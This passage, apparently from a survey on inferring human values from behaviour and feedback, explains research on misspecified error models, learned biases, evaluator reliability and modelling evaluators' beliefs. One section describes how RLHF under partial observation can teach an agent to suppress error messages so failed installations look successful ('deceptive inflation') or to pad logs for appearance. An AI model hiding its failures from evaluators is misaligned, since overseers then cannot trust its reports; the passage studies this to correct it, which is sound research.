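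*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for more kinds of mistake. It estimates a language model's preferences in repeated interactions with a partner, together with its imprecision, its tendency to repeat itself, its lapses and how often it plans only one step ahead. Estimating these jointly improves on fixing the error model in advance, because the estimated preferences then reflect uncertainty about the mistakes. However, that uncertainty covers only these kinds of mistake.

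### When the error model is slightly wrong

All these replies rely on a model of human error, and no such model will be exactly right. This matters because a small mistake in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

Steinhardt and Evans show how a standard model can draw the wrong conclusion from procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a tedious paper and starts on the last possible day. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident after six days that she cares less about the paper than about avoiding the work. An assistant built on that model might delete the task from her diary. Once she writes the paper, the learner attributes all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A learner that accounts for people's tendency to give too much weight to the present never becomes confident that she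 doesn't care about the paper.

Selecting the model that best predicts behaviour does not reliably separate values from mistakes. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work is right on 99% of days. A theory that correctly identifies the goal but misjudges two days is right on 98%, so selection favours the first theory, which wrongly predicts that the person would turn down a short cut to the goal.

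Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistaken assumptions about a person's behaviour are harmless. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that uses the noisily rational model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula, can tolerate some mistakes. If it is wrong only about how noisy the person is, it still ranks every course of action correctly. If the person errs in other ways but takes the best action more often than any other, the learner still identifies the best course of action but may rank the others wrongly.

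The second group includes noise that changes with context, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tries to model. Neither group includes an evaluator who usually picks the worse answer because it is longer, so the guarantees do not cover this error, one of the best-documented in comparison data.

Two other mistakes removed even the guarantee of finding the best course of action. The learner can be wrong about the discount factor, which is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, or about what the person's actions lead to. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate showed that even a tiny mistake about either can cause a large error. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that they rank all courses of action identically, 1 means that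 they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. If the learner is wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions by any amount, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward it infers and the true one.

Their example for the discount factor has a traveller who can go straight to a destination or make a detour in two legs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the traveller's discount factor is 0.90 and the AI assumes 0.91. Now suppose the reward changes by adding 900 points to the first leg of the detour and taking 1,000 off the second. The traveller values the detour the same as before, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, and so behaves the same way. The AI calculates that the detour has become 10 points worse, because 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. If the detour was better by less than 10 points before, the AI now favours the direct route. The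 AI cannot tell from behaviour which of the two rewards the traveller has, and larger offsetting amounts can make its error in valuing the detour arbitrarily large. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary by far more than 0.01.

The mistake about effects works similarly. On a slippery grid, a step to the right is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 point for each of these landings. Another takes away 1 point for landing directly right and gives 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step, so they produce the same behaviour. A learner that thinks steps always go straight would conclude that moving right is good under the first reward and bad under the second.

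Evaluators' feedback is ambiguous in a related way when they hold false beliefs about what an AI did. However, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that knowing how those beliefs arise can sometimes remove the ambiguity.

These are worst-case results, and a single pair of troublesome rewards is enough to break the guarantee. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic about ordinary cases. They do prove that, when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the inferred reward is badly wrong. But the proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

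Their positive theorem relies on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as some reward rises, it must not become more likely again as that reward rises further. If the condition holds with strength c, then:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper bound on the error. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence by a multiple of the mistake in the discount factor, but this bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 point and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 9. By comparison, moving from an even choice between two answers to a 90% preference for one of them is a divergence of only 0.37.

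The experiments are more reassuring than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted and overconfident agents on small grids, and novices in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate this play, then moved the learner's assumed model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large error in the reward.

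In each of these tests, however, the only unknown part of the reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The learner already knew that the player wanted to land on it. The tests therefore excluded large offsetting rewards like those in the detour example. Skalse and Abate criticise the theory on similar grounds. It assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. It also measures error by the numerical distance between rewards, so rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 count as almost the same even though they lead to opposite actions.

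The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove their counterexamples, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. A slightly wrong error model is much less dangerous when the designer already knows most of what the person wants, as in a landing game, than when the AI has to learn it from scratch.

People can also change while the AI observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who starts out making poor choices and improves with practice. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. The analysis assumes either that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero or that their behaviour settles into noisy rationality. An evaluator who keeps preferring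 longer answers to better ones fits neither assumption.

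## Learning people's biases from their behaviour

Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about their mistakes, and any specific assumption may be wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to assume as little as they could and learn the mistakes from data. In one of their examples, a student starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later, but a learner that had watched the same student plan other projects might be able to.

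### A neural network that plans like the person

Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and steps sometimes slipped sideways. One kind planned perfectly, and the other five each had a systematic bias. Of those five, one gave in to small rewards on the way to a large one, and another foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier route around it. An overconfident person underestimated the chance of slipping, an underconfident one overestimated it, and a short-sighted one planned only a few steps ahead. Each of the six also had a noisy version, for twelve in total.

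The learner modelled the person with a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard way to plan on a small map. It gives every square a value, then repeatedly updates it using the square's own reward and the value of the best square within reach, so each reward gradually affects the values of squares further away. The network performs ten such updates, but its weights are adjustable, so it can learn to make consistent planning mistakes.

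The network is also differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change in any weight or reward would change the planned actions. Researchers who know the rewards and the behaviour can therefore adjust the weights until the network plans as the person did. If they already have the weights, they can instead adjust the rewards until the network's behaviour matches the person's.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that adjusting the planner and the rewards together fails without some further assumption. Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions, and in both cases also assumed that the person plans the same way on similar grids. In the known-rewards method, the learner was given behaviour on 7,000 grids along with the true rewards, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 other grids. The near-rational method used no true rewards. It first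 trained the network to imitate a perfect planner on 7,000 simulated grids, then adjusted planner and rewards together to fit 8,000 grids of biased behaviour. Starting near rationality makes the network unlikely to end up as a planner that acts to minimise reward.

### What learning gained and what the network lost

The researchers scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measuring what fraction of the best possible true reward the plan earned. The table shows average scores for the six noise-free people, the six noisy people and all twelve.

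| How the learner models the person | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to imitate a noisily rational planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a near-rational start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact perfect planner, without a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

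Learning the planner beat assuming noisy rationality by about 7 to 10 points on average, mostly because it didn't require guessing how noisy the person was. For the noise-free people, five of whom had a systematic bias, assuming perfect rationality did as well as learning. Rohin Shah explained in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that this was partly because the score depended mostly on finding the most rewarding square, and a biased person who eventually reaches that square reveals where it is.

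The network itself reduced the reward recovered. When the person really was a perfect planner, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned networks recovered between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning. Their own averages put the loss and the benefit closer to equal, but the exact perfect planner did beat both learning methods for every noise-free person, including the biased ones. They did not test an exact planner that allows for noise, which would probably have been the strongest baseline.

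Without the near-rational start, a planner using the inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the near-rational start. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

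A year later, Shah told Filan that he would not bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of very capable AI. He expected an AI assistant to learn what people want mainly by reading, asking them questions and checking its plans with them, and to get much less than a fifth of that knowledge from watching their behaviour. He had also come to think that noisy rationality was a reasonable default, even though it handles systematic mistakes poorly.

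Later work avoided the network's loss of accuracy by removing the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains an ordinary neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples whose rewards are known. It scores close to the maximum on the 2019 benchmark, and on simulated robot-arm tasks it infers goals from very poor demonstrations about as well as those demonstrations allow. With enough data it approaches the best guess that Bayes' rule permits, but this guarantee still depends on the assumption that people behave the same way in training and in use.

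### Mistakes that reveal what a person wants

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner can often learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, gave the learner an exact model of each, and applied Bayes' rule. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

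Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner considers four possible sets of preferences. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, so the learner finds out almost nothing by watching. A driver who plans three steps ahead usually merges too, but goes off the road to overtake if they care a great deal about speed. Watching the three-step planner gives the learner about one bit of information, as much as narrowing four possibilities to two.

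The same can hold for evaluators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator who prefers long answers picks the shorter one 30% of the time when it is better and 2% of the time when it is worse. If each answer is equally likely to be better, this evaluator is right 64% of the time. But when the evaluator picks the shorter answer, it is 94% likely to be the better one, because the evaluator rarely picks it when it is worse. On average, each judgement provides 0.123 bits of information about which answer is better, slightly more than the 0.119 bits from an unbiased evaluator who is right 70% of the time.

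The learner benefits from a person's bias only if it models that bias. When Chan and colleagues had it treat irrational people as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A rough model was often enough, though. Accounting for a person's short-sightedness usually helped even if the learner assumed the wrong degree of it. These results come entirely from simulation. They show how much information mistakes contain, but not how to extract it from real people.

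Inexperience can also reveal what a person wants. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, but a beginner who gets a banana and switches buttons reveals a preference for apples. But in a grid with 25 possible goals, a learner that mistook a beginner for an experienced person ended up giving the true goal a probability barely above the initial 4%.

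People seem to use models of this sort when they watch each other. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), people watched a character use a key on the wrong door, putting a red gem permanently out of reach. They recognised at once that the character wanted the red gem. A noisily rational model instead gave more probability to the yellow gem, because it was the only one still obtainable. A model that allowed for limited planning and slips agreed closely with the viewers (a correlation of 0.87 across all the scenes). The researchers wrote that model by hand for a puzzle with three gems. Doing the same for everyone who judges a chatbot's answers would be hopeless, so it would help if a system could learn from experience what mistakes to expect.

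### Acquiring a prior from earlier tasks

A meta-learned prior does this for goals in Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward model is a neural network that reads images and has to work out a new task from a handful of demonstrations. On its own, such a network would overfit badly. Training therefore looks for starting weights, θ, from which a little learning goes a long way:

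1. Take a batch of earlier tasks and split each task's demonstrations into two sets.
2. For each task, start from θ and adjust the weights slightly to fit the first set: φ = θ − α × (gradient of the error on the first set).
3. Measure how well the adjusted weights φ explain the second set.
4. Change θ so that this measurement improves, and repeat with other tasks.

For a new task, the learner starts at θ and takes up to about 20 such steps on the new demonstrations. The starting point acts as a prior because a few steps cannot take the weights far from it. Suppose earlier tasks have taught a robot to start by keeping 1 metre away from people, and a new demonstration suggests 2 metres. A step that covers a quarter of the gap gives 1.25 metres. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if people's preferred distances are normally distributed around 1 metre and the error in the demonstration has three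 times their variance. Further steps weaken the prior. Xu and colleagues say that for deep networks the method only coarsely approximates Bayes' rule. Similarly, Filan said that the strength of the prior from the near-rational starting point used in 2019 depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses the learner had never encountered, with five demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 56% of tasks that involved fetching an object and taking it somewhere, compared with 48% for a network trained from scratch. On tasks that only involved walking to a target, the success rates were 91% and 90%. Ordinary pretraining on the earlier tasks led to success in 38% of the fetching tasks, which was worse than no pretraining, so the improvement came from optimising the starting point for quick learning.

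This prior covers goals but not mistakes. The method can learn without being told any true rewards because it assumes that every demonstration comes from a noisily rational expert. Learning to expect certain mistakes requires earlier cases in which the right answer is known, so that errors can be identified.

For example, suppose such a prior came from questions with an answer key, where 60% of evaluators were right 80% of the time and the other 40% picked the longer answer 90% of the time, regardless of quality. A new evaluator judges five pairs on a subject without an answer key and picks the longer answer every time. If longer answers are better half the time, a careful evaluator would do this about 3% of the time and a length-driven one 59% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new evaluator is 93% likely to be length-driven, so the learner can identify a systematic error without knowing any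 right answers in the new subject.

Shah and colleagues proposed something like this in 2019, suggesting meta-learning a prior over planners. As of late 2026, hardly anyone seems to have done it for evaluators' errors in RLHF. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), a cognitive science study, uses a similar technique, but to explain how people learn and decide rather than to correct their feedback. Most work on unreliable evaluators estimates their errors from scratch for each dataset.

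### Estimating errors in comparison data

Some methods rely on agreement between evaluators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a table for each evaluator of how often they give each verdict, depending on which verdict is correct. The method doesn't need to be given the correct verdicts. It alternates between estimating them, relying more on the evaluators currently rated as reliable, and using those estimates to update the reliability ratings. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates in the same way to estimate the probability that each label is correct, then weights the labels accordingly in training.

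This works well against careless evaluators but badly against a shared bias. Suppose seven of ten evaluators pick the longer answer 90% of the time, the other three pick the better answer 90% of the time, and the longer answer is better half the time. The majority nearly always favours the longer answer, so the calculation treats that answer as correct. It then rates the length-driven evaluators as about 90% reliable and the careful ones as 50% reliable, no better than chance. Consistency checks have the same weakness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes scoring evaluators by whether they give the same answer on another day, in another order or under different wording. That would expose people who have no settled opinion, but not someone who always picks the longer answer.

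Other methods estimate how reliable each individual judgement is. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024), an early version of this idea, adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula for how well an evaluator's choice is expected to match their real preference. In a setting where evaluators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

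*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* objects that such methods rate the situation but ignore the evaluator's choice. A choice that goes against a known bias is especially good evidence, as when an evaluator who favours long answers picks the short one. The study therefore has a language model estimate how likely a bias is to explain each choice, and gives less weight to choices where that likelihood is high.

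The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. After ordinary training on these labels, a small Mistral model gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. With the adjusted weights it reached 68%, up from 42% before any training. If the judge cannot tell good labels from biased ones, the biased answer leads by three to one. But a minority of good labels can win if the judge gives them enough weight. For example, if three biased labels count for 0.1 each and one correct label counts for 0.9, the correct answer leads by 0.9 to 0.3.

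The results followed that pattern. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Lower weights also cannot help when every evaluator makes the same mistake, because then none of the labels is correct.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and allows a label to be reversed. Each comparison gets a reliability w between 0 and 1, and

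P(observed choice) = ½ + (w − ½) · m

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the policy's implied preference agrees with the choice. At w = ½ the comparison has no effect, and below that it counts in the opposite direction. The formula also contains the old ambiguity in miniature. Replacing every w with 1 − w and reversing every preference leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Something other than the choices, such as a penalty for distrusting people, has to rule out the reading in which evaluators reliably pick what they dislike.

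A small set of checked answers can provide that outside information. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, note that error rates which vary from item to item generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone. Their method trains a network to predict two rates for each response: μ, the chance that evaluators reject it if it is good, and ν, the chance that they accept it if it is bad. It tunes these predictions until the corrected labels match the pattern of the checked ones on similar responses. The correction is:

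share that is really good = (share accepted − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If evaluators reject 10% of good responses and accept 60% of bad ones, and they accept 75% of a group of responses, then half of that group is good. Pan and colleagues prove that training on corrected labels gives the right result on average if the estimated error rates are correct. They report that it beats earlier methods for cleaning labels.

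However, when evaluators are easy to fool, a small error in ν can change the estimate a lot. If the true value of ν were 70% instead of 60%, the share of good responses would be 25%, half the previous estimate. The proof also requires μ + ν to be below 1, which means that evaluators must accept good responses more often than bad ones. Pan and colleagues suggest getting the checked answers from expert audits or from repeated judgements of the same item. An audit can reveal a systematic error if the experts don't share it, but repeating the judgements will only reproduce the error.

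### Where the known answers come from

Cases with known answers are easier to find than one might expect. Filan mentions the economics trick of paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does, so researchers know exactly how much people value each outcome, assuming they want to win. Trivia, programs with tests and games with an obvious goal can also work.

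Questions with known answers are a biased sample. A question usually has an answer key because somebody was able to check the answer, and evaluators tend to judge such questions better than the ones where a correction is most needed. An evaluator who is careful with trivia may judge a legal argument they can't follow by its length or confidence, and the trivia data would not reveal that change. Shah and colleagues admitted that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and called the assumption of a constant planner across tasks very strong.

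The tasks can also change while the evaluator stays the same. In the earlier example, five picks for the longer answer made the new evaluator 93% likely to be length-driven, assuming that longer answers are better half the time. Suppose that in a new subject they are better 90% of the time. A careful evaluator would then pick the longer answer in 74% of pairs, and the same five picks would make the evaluator only 64% likely to be length-driven. A learner that kept the old assumption would still put the probability at 93% and would discount good judgements because they resembled a known mistake.

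Psychologists may have made a similar error. People who learn by trial and error seem to give too much weight to good news and to evidence for what they already believe. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulated an ideal Bayesian learner with neither bias, then fitted the standard model to its choices, and the fit showed both biases. An ideal learner changes its mind less as evidence accumulates, but the standard model assumes a constant learning rate, so the slowdown appears as bias. An error prior trained on such estimates would include biases that people might not have.

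There is a little evidence on how well corrections transfer. The study of altered rationality trained one model on 205 questions covering eight biases and tested it on anchoring questions from the other, much larger dataset. The model answered 44% correctly, compared with 38% for the untrained model. The gain is modest, and anchoring was already among the biases in the training set. No one has shown comparable transfer to a bias absent from the training data.

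Better training cases would come from questions that have an answer key but that the evaluators cannot judge well. Wen and colleagues created such conditions by giving people three minutes to check claims about a long passage. A prior learned from many evaluators working under similar limits would at least include the mistakes people make when they cannot check an answer. Researchers would still have to assume that people who lack the time to check make the same kinds of mistakes as people who lack the ability. They can test this assumption only on questions that somebody else can answer.

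## Modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did

Some mistakes in feedback arise because evaluators can't see everything the AI did. The people who approved of the robot hand wanted it to grasp the ball, just as its designers did, but they misjudged where the hand was and thought it had succeeded. Their approval was reasonable given that belief. A learner with an accurate model of what they believed could infer their values from their approval without copying the mistake.

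Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what ordinary RLHF does when evaluators see only part of an AI's behaviour. This problem grows as AI agents browse websites and run commands in the background, because few users read the full record. In their theory, the evaluator forms a belief about what the AI actually did, then judges by the average value of the possibilities, with the usual Bradley-Terry noise. The reward model therefore learns how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator, and training pushes the AI towards behaviour that looks better.

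### Hidden errors and needless proof

In one example, an agent sets up software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. People dislike a hidden failure more than a visible one, so hiding it subtracts a further, say, 1 point.

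An evaluator who finds only the driver in the log can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose that the installation works half the time and the evaluator thinks the two explanations equally likely. The average values are then:

| What the agent does after the driver | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
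| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

An open failure brings the total to −4. Evaluators value a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. Hiding errors therefore gains 2 points of apparent value whenever the installation fails, and RLHF teaches the agent to do it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy looks better to evaluators than the truly best policy does and they overestimate it more. Here, evaluators overestimate the policy that hides errors by 1.5 points on average and the best policy by 0. The definition applies whether or not the system is trying to deceive anyone.

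With these numbers, a policy benefits from hiding errors until the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. But making evaluators more suspicious can cause the opposite problem, in which a policy gives up something of value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. A policy overjustifies if it performs worse than the best policy but evaluators underestimate its performance by less.

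In their example, an agent has installed Python, worth 1 point, and may add the NumPy library. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and each happens half the time. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A "verbose" setting confirms a success but fills the log with output the evaluator would rather not read, which subtracts, say, 1 point. The quiet installation is worth 3 points on average and the verbose one 2.5. But if the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, the quiet one looks worth 0.75, and RLHF selects the verbose one. If the evaluator instead thinks the chance is 90%, an agent that stops after Python appears to be worth 5.5 points, because it gets credit for an installation it never tried.

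Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF must produce at least one of these failures whenever the policy it prefers is not truly the best and the best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The average gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, its gap must be larger, so evaluators must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

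An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly could work out how often silence hides a failure, so their errors would cancel on average. Real evaluators can't do this, particularly while training keeps changing the policy.

### Crediting the judgement to the belief

The remedy is to leave the evaluators' view as it is and change how the learner interprets their judgements. Lang and colleagues at first described a belief as a probability for every possible course of events, which soon becomes unmanageable. A log of 20 commands that each succeed or fail allows more than a million. They suggested that practical work should instead model what people expect about the features that matter to them. Lang and Forré developed this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their account has three ingredients:

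- **Features** are the aspects of an outcome that the evaluator cares about. Write f₁(y) for how far the first feature is really present in outcome y.
- **Rewards** are what each feature is worth to the evaluator, w₁ for the first feature and so on.
- **Beliefs** are how far the evaluator thinks each feature is present after seeing observation o, written b₁(o) and so on.

The judgement depends on the beliefs, and the true value depends on the facts:

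judgement of o = b₁(o)·w₁ + b₂(o)·w₂ + …

true value of y = f₁(y)·w₁ + f₂(y)·w₂ + …

The same rewards appear in both lines. The learner uses the first line to infer the rewards from the evaluators' judgements, then uses the second to train the policy. Ordinary RLHF in effect puts what the AI actually did into the first line, as if evaluators' beliefs were always correct. When those beliefs are wrong, RLHF fits the judgements by assigning the wrong rewards to features.

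Suppose the robot hand's evaluators care about two features, "ball held" (with weight w₁) and "fingers near ball" (with weight w₂). They give a score of 5 to a front view that they believe shows both, and 1 to a side view that they believe shows only fingers near the ball. So w₁ + w₂ = 5 and w₂ = 1, which makes holding the ball worth 4. When the hand is in front of the ball without holding it, its fingers are still near the ball, so its true value is 1. An ordinary reward model trained on the front view would have given it 5.

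Evaluators can also be uncertain about what the AI did. If they think there is a 60% chance that a blurry clip shows a grasp, and are certain that it shows the fingers near the ball, the formula predicts a score of 0.6 × 4 + 1 = 3.4. A learner that has only comparisons can infer only the differences between scores, so it would also need a clip of an obvious miss, with neither feature, to serve as zero. A clip that appears to show a grasp would then score 5 points more than the miss, and one where the hand is visibly only near the ball would score 1 point more.

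### When the true values can be recovered

With the front view alone, the learner can infer only that the two rewards add up to 5. They could be 4 and 1, 0 and 5, or 10 and −5, and more front views would not narrow this down. A real grasp is worth 5 in every case, but a false one could be worth anything. This ambiguity matters only once the policy produces one of the two features without the other.

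Lang and Forré's general condition, which they call completeness, is that the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature combinations that evaluators have believed they saw. The true value of every outcome can then be recovered from the evaluators' judgements. For example, suppose the ball could rest on the robot's wrist, held but nowhere near the fingers. The features of this outcome are those of the front-view belief minus those of the side-view belief, so it is worth 5 − 1 = 4 points, even if no evaluator ever believed they saw it. If the features of a possible outcome cannot be written as such a sum, the judgements do not determine its value.

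The method gets around the impossibility theorem for inferring values from behaviour by having the designer supply the belief model, a kind of feedback-error model, instead of trying to learn the evaluator's mistakes and values together. Even with a perfect belief model, some values may stay ambiguous.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the software examples with simulated evaluators. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. When the learner was given the evaluators' exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the CUDA case in the table, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the error-hiding instruction, so the evaluator's choices determine only the average value of the two. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 11 and 11 fit the choices as well as 21 for success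 with errors hidden and 1 for success without. A learner that settles on the second pair will hide errors. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted some ambiguity there too.

Another example in the paper shows that some of the values that fit the feedback can produce a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would. A cautious learner could avoid policies whose value is still ambiguous. The paper recommends research on this but does not offer a method.

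Lang and colleagues prove that, in cases without ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs produces only a proportionally small error in the inferred values. How small the error must be depends on how different the beliefs are from one another. In the example with a front and a side view, a learner that assumed evaluators were 95% sure of the apparent grasp, when they were completely sure, would value holding the ball at 4.2 instead of 4. Inverse reinforcement learning has no such guarantee when the learner is slightly wrong about how a person discounts the future.

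Now suppose the evaluators had seen only two blurry clips, which they thought 50% and 55% likely to show a grasp. Their scores would be 3.0 and 3.2. If the learner took the second belief to be 60%, it would attribute the 0.2-point difference to a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 5. It would then conclude that each feature is worth 2 points and overvalue the false grasp by one point. An error of the same size distorts the learned values far more here because the two beliefs are so close.

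### Covering the evaluator's beliefs

Writing down what every evaluator believes about every chatbot output is infeasible, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A belief model "covers" the evaluator's if, for any rewards the evaluator gives their own features, some weights on the model's features reproduce both the evaluator's judgements and the true values. A complete model that covers the evaluator's recovers the true values, even though no one has identified the evaluator's own features.

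A model can cover the evaluator by using a longer list of features than the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator gives a weight of 4 to "ball held" and 1 to "fingers near ball", while the model's features are "ball held loosely", "ball held firmly" and "fingers near ball". Weights of 4, 4 and 1 then reproduce the evaluator's scoring, provided that the first two features add up to "ball held" both in what really happened and in what the evaluator believed.

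Lang and Forré propose taking the features from inside a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. Such a network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and a weighted sum of these numbers often tracks a recognisable concept. In outline, the method would work like this:

1. Give the foundation model what the evaluator saw, and use its internal features as the beliefs.
2. Fit weights to these features so that they predict the evaluator's judgements.
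3. Give the foundation model the full record of what happened, and apply the same weights to get a corrected reward.
4. Train the policy on that reward.

This is appealing because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing probably represents most of what people care about. But the more features there are, the harder it is to learn what each is worth. With the three features above, judgements of only apparently firm grasps and obvious near misses don't determine the value of a loose grasp. With 10,000 features, the learner may need judgements based on 10,000 beliefs, none of which is a combination of the others. InstructGPT's training data covered more than 10,000 prompts, so quantity is not an obstacle. Variety is harder to get, because if evaluators never suspect a certain kind of concealment, no number of judgements will reveal how much they would mind it. Preferring small weights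 would resolve what the judgements leave undetermined, but only by adding an assumption about what people value.

### Where the correction could fail

The foundation model has to misinterpret what happened wherever the evaluators do. Suppose it detects from a shadow that the hand is in front of the ball, but the evaluators mistake this for a grasp and give it 5 points. The model's features for the front view of this false grasp show only "fingers near ball". If the data contain equal numbers of real grasps from the front (5 points), false grasps from the front (5 points) and false grasps from the side (1 point), the best-fitting rewards are 2 for holding the ball and 3 for having the fingers near it. A false grasp therefore gets 3 points, which is only halfway from the original 5 to the true 1. If the model never made such mistakes, its features for what the evaluators saw would be the same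 as those for what happened, and the method would reduce to ordinary RLHF.

The opposite error occurs when the model overestimates how easily evaluators are fooled. If the evaluators spot the shadow and give the false grasp 1 point, but the model predicts that they were fooled, the same calculation values a real grasp at 3 points instead of 5. The foundation model therefore has to match people's perception and knowledge quite closely, which gets harder as models become more perceptive than the people they are meant to imitate. Developers could prompt or train the model to reason like a hurried evaluator, but they would have to check its predictions against what evaluators actually believe.

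The formula also assumes that judgements are weighted sums. An evaluator who thinks a clip is 50% likely to show a grasp would then give exactly half credit for the grasp, for a total of 3 points. A cautious evaluator might give a total of 2, and the learner would conclude that holding the ball is worth 2 points instead of 4. Features can also interact, as when a firm grip is good on a ball and bad on an egg. Adding a feature for each combination solves this in principle, but 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs.

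*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum for a related problem. It traces how a wrong model of the environment leads to wrong beliefs about hidden states, then to wrong features and a wrong reward. Its analysis also covers rewards that are not weighted sums, by carrying an extra error term through to the final bound. This is reassuring if a weighted sum is nearly right, but much less so if a few interactions between features matter a great deal.

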